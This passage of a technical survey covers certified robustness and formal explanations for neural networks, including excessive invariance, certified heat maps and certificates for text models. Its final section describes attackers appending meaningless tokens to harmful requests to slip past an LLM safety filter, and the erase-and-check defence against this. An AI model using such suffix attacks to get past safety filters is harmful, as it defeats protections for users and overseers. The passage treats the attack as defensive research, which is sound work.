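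Pr(F(z) = F(x₀) | z agrees with x₀ on S) ≥ δ,

where z comes from a chosen distribution of inputs. Setting δ to 1 recovers the exact definition. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes such sets as an alternative to ones that are sufficient throughout a ball.

The difference matters most where adversarial examples are rare. In the example network at ε = 0.8, the exact minimal sufficient set is {x2}. If z is uniformly distributed over the square, the network assigns it class B only 2.1% of the time. The empty set is therefore sufficient for δ = 0.95, and the explanation leaves out x2, the one input that can change the decision.

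The deletion algorithm also relies on sufficient sets staying sufficient when inputs are added, and probabilistic sets may not. Fixing x1 at 1 raises the share of class B from 2.1% to 3.1%, so for δ = 0.975 the empty set is sufficient but {x1} is not. Therefore, even when no single input can be dropped from a set, dropping several at once may leave a sufficient set.

In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) compute sets that pass this weaker, one-at-a-time check, and find that most of them are fully minimal. Their algorithms run in polynomial time for decision trees and several kinds of logical classifier, where a program can count exactly how many inputs lead to each answer.

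Neural networks are not among these classifiers. For general logical circuits, finding a small probabilistic set is complete for NP^PP, which here means searching over sets and solving a counting problem for each one. With a neural network, one normally has to estimate the probability from samples. If the predicted class stays the same on all 1,000 random samples, one can be 95% confident that it does so on at least 99.7% of the distribution, but this does not rule out inputs that change the class.

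Izza and colleagues call LIME, SHAP and saliency maps unsound and unfit for high-risk uses. They point out that the features in such an explanation can be consistent with both approving and rejecting a loan, in which case the explanation doesn't show why the bank rejected an application.

### Counting minimal sets

Importance scores can also come from exact sets. Formal feature attribution lists the minimal sets of inputs for a decision and scores each input by the share of those sets that include it.

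A feature's score depends on whether one counts minimal sufficient sets or minimal contrastive sets. The student in the earlier admissions example had three minimal sufficient sets, {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}. Each of the four features appears in two of them, so all four score 2/3. Of the five minimal contrastive sets, work experience (W) and grades (G) each appear in three, so they score 0.6, while the other two features each appear in two and score 0.4.

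Izza and Marques-Silva list both the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal contrastive sets of inputs for neural networks within an L_p ball. A logic solver proposes which inputs to free, and a verifier looks for a counterexample. If one exists, the free inputs contain a minimal contrastive set. Otherwise, the fixed inputs contain a minimal sufficient set. The program extracts that set, adds a rule that prevents the solver from proposing it again, and repeats until the solver has nothing new to propose.

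Since the number of minimal sets can be exponential, they stopped after 100 contrastive sets per image. This still took an average of 253 seconds for traffic signs and 7,133 seconds for MNIST. On one traffic sign, the sets averaged 59 pixels each and together covered 160.

Each set on the list is exact if the verifier is sound and complete, and the sufficient sets keep their full guarantee. Any input with a score above zero is provably relevant, even if the list is incomplete. But if the list is incomplete, the size of the score is only an estimate whose error is unknown, because the first 100 sets may not be typical of the rest. A score of zero proves that an input is irrelevant only if the list is complete.

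### Certifying the heat map itself

The remaining methods concern the stability of the explanation. Attackers can alter a heat map drastically with an invisible change to the picture while the predicted class stays the same. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels of the map against such attacks:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the picture 100 times and compute a heat map for each noisy copy.
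2. In each map, label the top K% of pixels 1 and all others 0.
3. For each pixel, test whether one label would win more than 75% of the vote over all possible noise. If so, certify that label, and otherwise leave the pixel undecided.

This method is randomized smoothing with a vote for every pixel. At σ = 0.15, the certified labels hold within an L_2 radius of 0.10 with 99.9% confidence. That radius is small for a 224 by 224 colour image, because it allows a change of one brightness step in about 650 of the 150,528 values.

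The certificate covers only the voted map, so the original map can still change. It also does not guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same, so a pixel certified as important need not belong to any sufficient set.

Anani and colleagues applied this certification to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. They measured the share of pixels that were certified. They also measured localization by arranging four pictures from different classes in a grid and counting how many of the certified important pixels fell in the right picture. They computed maps for both the input pixels and the network's last spatial layer, and enlarged the coarser maps from that layer to the size of the picture.

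| Family | Methods | Maps at the input | Maps at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, input × gradient, LRP | LRP second most stable overall; almost no certified pixels for the others | gradient and guided backpropagation very stable, but localization no better than chance |
| Perturbation | RISE, occlusion | RISE the most stable of all | both stable and well localized |
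| Activation | CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Layer-CAM | poor on both measures | mostly stable and well localized |

RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and LRP, which passes the output score back through the layers, had the best overall balance. Removing the pixels certified as important under these two methods also reduced the classifier's confidence fastest.

A stable importance map is not necessarily informative. On ResNet-18, the gradient and guided backpropagation maps at the last layer were nearly the same grid pattern for every picture. Almost all of their pixels were certifiable, although the pattern had little to do with the picture's content.

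Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, certify a region around an input in which an explanation stays accurate. For example, if LIME approximates a network near the input with a linear formula, they look for the largest L_∞ ball in which that formula still matches the network closely enough. Their program enlarges the ball until it finds a point where the match is too poor, then narrows down the radius by bisection. It needs only the network's outputs. Robustness certification is the special case in which the explanation is a constant.

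The guarantee is probabilistic, and its strength depends on how much of the ball violates the requirement. If the violating region fills 1% of the ball, 1,000 uniformly random queries will all miss it about once in 23,000 attempts, but if it fills only a millionth, they will all miss it 99.9% of the time. Dhurandhar and colleagues also have an adaptive version that concentrates its queries where the match is worst, but it too can miss a small violating region, which a verifier would have to rule out.

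## What a certificate does not show about a decision's basis

A network's decision can be provably unaffected by changes to certain pixels within the ball even if those pixels matter to what the picture shows. The proof also doesn't establish that the network has a good reason for its answer.

### Changes that a network should not ignore

An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered input whose true class has changed although the network's answer has not, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

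Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced such examples with a network that can also run backwards. It converts a photograph into a list of as many numbers as the photograph has pixel values. Of these, 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest have no effect on the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to turn the list into a picture. The picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as that of ResNet-18, a standard network. The changes had no size limit, however, so the experiment does not show whether the same thing happens within a perturbation ball.

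*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 follow-up by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, gives a toy example in which a classifier ignores inputs that matter to the true class. The task is to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. One classifier ignores ten of the 500 coordinates and is still nearly 100% accurate on test points. A verifier could correctly prove that those ten coordinates never affect the classifier's answer. But changing only those coordinates, by an L_2 distance of at most 0.83, can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one, which changes its true class.

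The same paper describes an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. If a picture contains only pure black and white, no L_∞ change below 0.5 affects the rounded version, so the classifier is robust at every radius below 0.5, whatever it does after rounding. A person would see extra strokes drawn in grey with a brightness of 0.45, but the rounding would erase them.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) looked for the same problem in trained networks. For each of 100 MNIST test images, a program searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the test image towards that digit within a set limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. At an L_∞ radius of 0.4, a black pixel can brighten to 0.4 and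 a white one can fade to 0.6, which is enough to add or weaken a stroke. Forty people then classified the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

| Alteration | Size of the change | Images that people put in a new class |
|---|---|---|
| L_0, by program | 26 pixels on average, when successful | 55% |
| L_∞, by program | 0.3 | 21% |
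| L_∞, by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| L_∞, by program | 0.4 | 37% |
| L_∞, by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

They tested these images on a network trained for certification, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the program's images at that radius, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time. A network that always gave the original label would get almost the same results, since people saw a new class in 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The certificates are mathematically correct, but the assumption that the original label applies to the whole ball is wrong.

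Networks without robust training agreed with people more often. On the successful L_∞ alterations of size 0.3, an ordinary network agreed 33% of the time, while a network trained on adversarial examples at that radius never did.

This also affects current results. The AD-CERT network described earlier certifies 94% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3. If the true class can change within that radius for 26% of the images, as in the hand-made sample, then for at least 20% of the test images the network provably gives the wrong answer somewhere in the certified ball.

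### Would a smaller radius be enough?

An obvious reply is that these radii are too large. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L_∞ distance between the closest training images of different classes, after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images.

| Dataset | Typical radius | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
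| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

At these radii, the balls around images of different classes do not overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust at all of these images. One such classifier gives each point the class of the nearest image.

Separation does not guarantee that the label stays correct inside the ball, though. The MNIST balls don't overlap at a radius of 0.3 either, since twice 0.3 is less than the separation of 0.737, but people still saw a new class in about a quarter of the altered images. Those images lie between the dataset's images, so the dataset has no labels for them.

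On CIFAR-10, the problem already appears at the usual radius of 8/255, but less often. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 attacked test images that its best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. By the study's criteria, 727 of the images, about 7% of the whole test set, no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of those 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had drawn a recognizable object of another class. A network certified at this radius around one of the original images would have to ignore that object. The 7% is a rough figure because the study was small and the attacks targeted only one network.

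For larger photographs, the changes known to alter what people see are much bigger than anything certified. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks to design changes with an L_2 size of 30 and showed people each picture for a fifth of a second. About 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. The ImageNet certificates in this report stop at a radius of 3. Excessive invariance is therefore a serious objection to MNIST certificates at 0.3 or 0.4 and a modest one at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but these experiments give little reason to worry about it on ImageNet.

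Training can also reduce the problem. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained MNIST networks at a radius of 0.3 and tested them on 100 attacked images and 100 hand-made invariance-based examples. Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy on the attacked images from 0% to 88.9% but lowered accuracy on the invariance-based examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave 79.0% and 71.0% respectively, but it required correct labels for the altered images, which ten volunteers supplied. When they instead retrained the ordinary network on altered images with their original labels, its accuracy on normal digits fell to 7.9%.

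### Harmless changes outside the ball

If a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, a person would hardly notice. But 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white, so the L_∞ distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible, and the L_2 distance is about 6.3. No certificate in the earlier tables covers this change.

This is also true of ordinary photographs. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared every CIFAR-10 test image with a rotated, scaled and shifted copy, and found that none of the copies fell within the usual L_p balls. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that rotations and shifts caused errors in the best classifiers of the time, and that training on randomly rotated and shifted images gave relatively little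 protection.

The ball also contains many pictures that no camera would take. This is acceptable in security, because an attacker can submit any picture. It matters more for explanations, where a single unnatural picture can be the only reason a pixel has to stay fixed. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva define a version of local robustness that covers only inputs satisfying stated constraints. Excluding impossible inputs can remove counterexamples but never add any, so every sufficient set remains sufficient and some smaller sets may become sufficient. However, someone has to write down the constraints, which is realistic for a table of personal data, where a rule can link age to other entries, but much harder for photographs.

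Other researchers replace the pixel ball with a different set, such as the images a generator produces as its inputs vary. The VNN-COMP 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues includes a benchmark in which a generator draws the road ahead of a car from five numbers: the distance to an obstacle and four values that control the surroundings. The verifier checks that a second network estimates roughly the right distance from every picture the generator can draw within small ranges of those numbers. If the generator is good, the set consists of road scenes, but the proof does not cover scenes that the generator cannot draw. A ball around the values in a network's hidden layer has a different weakness, since it can contain points that no input produces.

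Hanjiang Hu and colleagues certify classifiers for ranges of camera movement, which suits a robot whose camera shakes or turns slightly. Their method requires a three-dimensional model of the scene and does not cover other changes, such as lighting.

Chuqin Geng and colleagues proposed in 2022 to define the set by the pattern of active and inactive neurons that its inputs produce. In the example network, h2 is inactive whenever x1 is at most x2. The margin is then 1.5 + h1, which is at least 1.5, so every such input gets class A, however far it is from (1, 0). On MNIST, the patterns they verified covered 84% of the data. But a person can't tell from an activation pattern which pictures it includes, and some of them may belong to another class.

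An explanation can also be defined without a distance limit, as in the earliest definitions. But for an image network, the sufficient set then usually covers most of the picture.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image by choosing the closest example. Any practical set of changes will therefore include some that matter or leave out some that don't.

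### What a local proof implies about other inputs

Izza and Marques-Silva raise a more basic objection, based on the boundary points described earlier, where an arbitrarily small change alters the answer. In one of their examples, a model with a single input is trained on five points, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1 in class 1, and learns a threshold of about 0.6946. All five training points are robust at a radius of 0.005, but a point at the threshold is not robust at any radius.

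They also searched for such points in 13 binarized networks, a simplified kind that suits logic solvers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For every network, the solver found two inputs that differed by the smallest possible step but that the network assigned to different classes. Most searches took a few seconds, and the longest took under three minutes.

From this they conclude that robustness certification is futile, and that any classifier declared locally robust from sampled inputs "is guaranteed not to be so". This goes too far, because a certificate at a test image guarantees only that the class is constant in that one ball, and boundary points elsewhere do not contradict it. The argument does refute the inference from "every image we checked was robust" to "this network is robust", which phrases like "a certified network" encourage.

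One statistical answer is that certified accuracy on new images from the same source should be within about half a percentage point of the 93.98% measured on 10,000 test images. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that the source may differ from what people assume, because researchers infer it from a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, and that unlikely inputs can still occur.

A better approach is to compute a certificate for every new input, which a Lipschitz network does in a single run, and to refuse to answer when the radius is too small. The example network's margin has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the L_∞ norm, so if the system refuses whenever the top class leads by 0.2 or less, every answer it gives has a certified radius of at least 0.1. Boundary points still exist, but the system refuses to answer on them. This works well for robustness but is much less practical for verified explanations,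 which take seconds to hours per image with the methods of the earlier sections.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a stronger negative result. For any classifier of n-by-n images, and for every class except possibly one, a small change can alter the classification of all but a tiny fraction of the images in that class. In the L_2 norm, this change grows only as √n, while the distance between two random images grows as n. But the theorem covers all possible images, nearly all of which look like random noise, so it doesn't rule out a classifier that is robust at almost every real photograph.

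### Do robust networks use better features?

Some researchers have hoped that robust training would make networks rely on the features that people use. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this in 2018. A simplified version of their example has one strong feature, which equals the true class (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature averages 0.03 times the true class, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features averages 300 times the true class, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But moving each weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class reverses the sign of that average, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and changing that feature by less than 1 doesn't affect its decision. Robust training would therefore lead to a classifier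 that relies on the strong feature, though it would be less accurate on unchanged inputs.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues looked for weak features of this kind in real images in 2019. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63% of unaltered test images correctly. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to identify the classes in unaltered images, although people can't see them. Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features.

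Later work by Yang and colleagues disputes the idea that robustness must reduce accuracy, arguing that the classes in real datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both robust and accurate. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods that generalize badly to new images. Gaziv and colleagues provide the best evidence that robust training brings networks closer to human perception. Image changes designed with an ordinary network hardly affected what people saw, while those designed with robust networks made people choose one particular wrong category out of nine about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The match was incomplete, since people typically needed changes about twice as large as the robust networks did.

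However, a robust feature can still be the wrong one for a classifier to use. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half helps to identify an 8, and L_∞ changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this feature would presumably be of little use for handwritten digits in general. They also construct a task in which the true class is the sign of a feature that is always ½ or −½, so a change of slightly more than ½ can reverse the sign. A second feature, equal to 1 or −1, nearly always agrees with the true class in the cleaned-up training data but rarely helps outside it. A classifier that uses only the second feature is almost perfectly accurate on that data and robust to changes of 0.99, so it would be certified as more robust than a classifier that uses the correct feature.

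In 2022, Mazda Moayeri and colleagues found the same tendency in real networks. The 20 adversarially trained classifiers they tested on five image collections relied more on the background than ordinary classifiers did. Robust training seems to favour features that only a large change to the image can alter. Object shapes are often such features, which would explain the results of Gaziv and colleagues, but backgrounds often are too.

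A verifier could test for reliance on the background by letting only the background pixels vary and checking whether the predicted class can change. A counterexample would prove that the background matters. A proof of robustness would show much less, because grass cannot turn into sand within a radius of 8/255, so the network might identify cows by the grass and still pass. A meaningful test would need a far larger radius than anyone can certify for a photograph.

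### Text and language models

L_p balls suit text even less well than images, because words are separate units with nothing halfway between "good" and "bad". La Malfa and colleagues instead drew balls around embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, but most points in such a ball do not correspond to any word. The ball may contain no other word, or it may contain an opposite, because words such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings. Small edits, such as inserting "not", can also reverse a text's meaning. An insertion moves all the later words, so a ball around a text of fixed length doesn't include the edited text.

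Most certificates for text therefore use lists of permitted substitutions. If each of 20 words has four permitted synonyms, there are 5^20 versions of the text, about 95 trillion. Robin Jia and colleagues showed in 2019 that interval bounds can cover them all at once. For each word, they took the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the original and its substitutes, and trained networks on the resulting bounds. These networks were 75% accurate on film reviews when a program chose the most damaging substitutions it could find, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on examples of substitutions. Gregory Bonaert and colleagues extended synonym certificates to small transformers in 2021, using a form of zonotope. The value of these proofs depends on the lists, because a "synonym" that changes the meaning of a particular sentence leads to the same excessive invariance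 as a redrawn digit.

General-purpose verifiers handle only tiny networks. The one sentence-classification benchmark at VNN-COMP 2025, safeNLP, uses a network with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. A separate language model first converts each sentence into those 30 numbers, and the proof does not cover that step. As a result, a proved region of numbers may contain few real sentences, or sentences with a different meaning. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who developed the method behind the benchmark, call this problem the embedding gap.

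Large language models are also transformers, whose attention layers are hard to verify. The two networks in the competition's transformer benchmark, which is for images, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The language model Kimi K2 is more than ten million times as large. The benchmark's designers replaced the usual normalization step with a simpler one to make verification easier, and used an L_∞ radius of only 1/255.

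For a chatbot, it is also unclear what should stay the same. Many replies to one question can be equally good, so a certificate has to concern some property of the reply or the prompt. Aounon Kumar and colleagues chose the label that a safety filter gives to a prompt. Their 2023 method, erase-and-check, protects against attackers who add meaningless text to a harmful request to get it past the filter. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at the end, the method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on each version. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. One version is the original request, so the attack fails whenever the filter labels that request harmful.

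With Llama 2 as the filter, this method certified the detection of 92% of harmful requests, while 94% of harmless ones passed. The proof doesn't require analyzing the network, so the filter can be any size. But the guarantee covers only added text, not a request that an attacker has rephrased. If the extra tokens can be anywhere in the prompt, the computation also grows quickly, because there are 161,700 ways to remove three tokens from a prompt of 100.

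Isha Chaudhary and colleagues took a statistical approach in 2024. They generated random sets of prompts that differed only in the demographic group they mentioned, checked the replies for bias, and calculated a range for the probability of an unbiased response. The method needs only the replies, so it works even for commercial models whose weights are secret. The result describes typical prompts from the chosen distribution. It cannot exclude a rare wording that makes the model treat two groups differently, whereas a certificate over a whole perturbation ball would rule out that kind of case.
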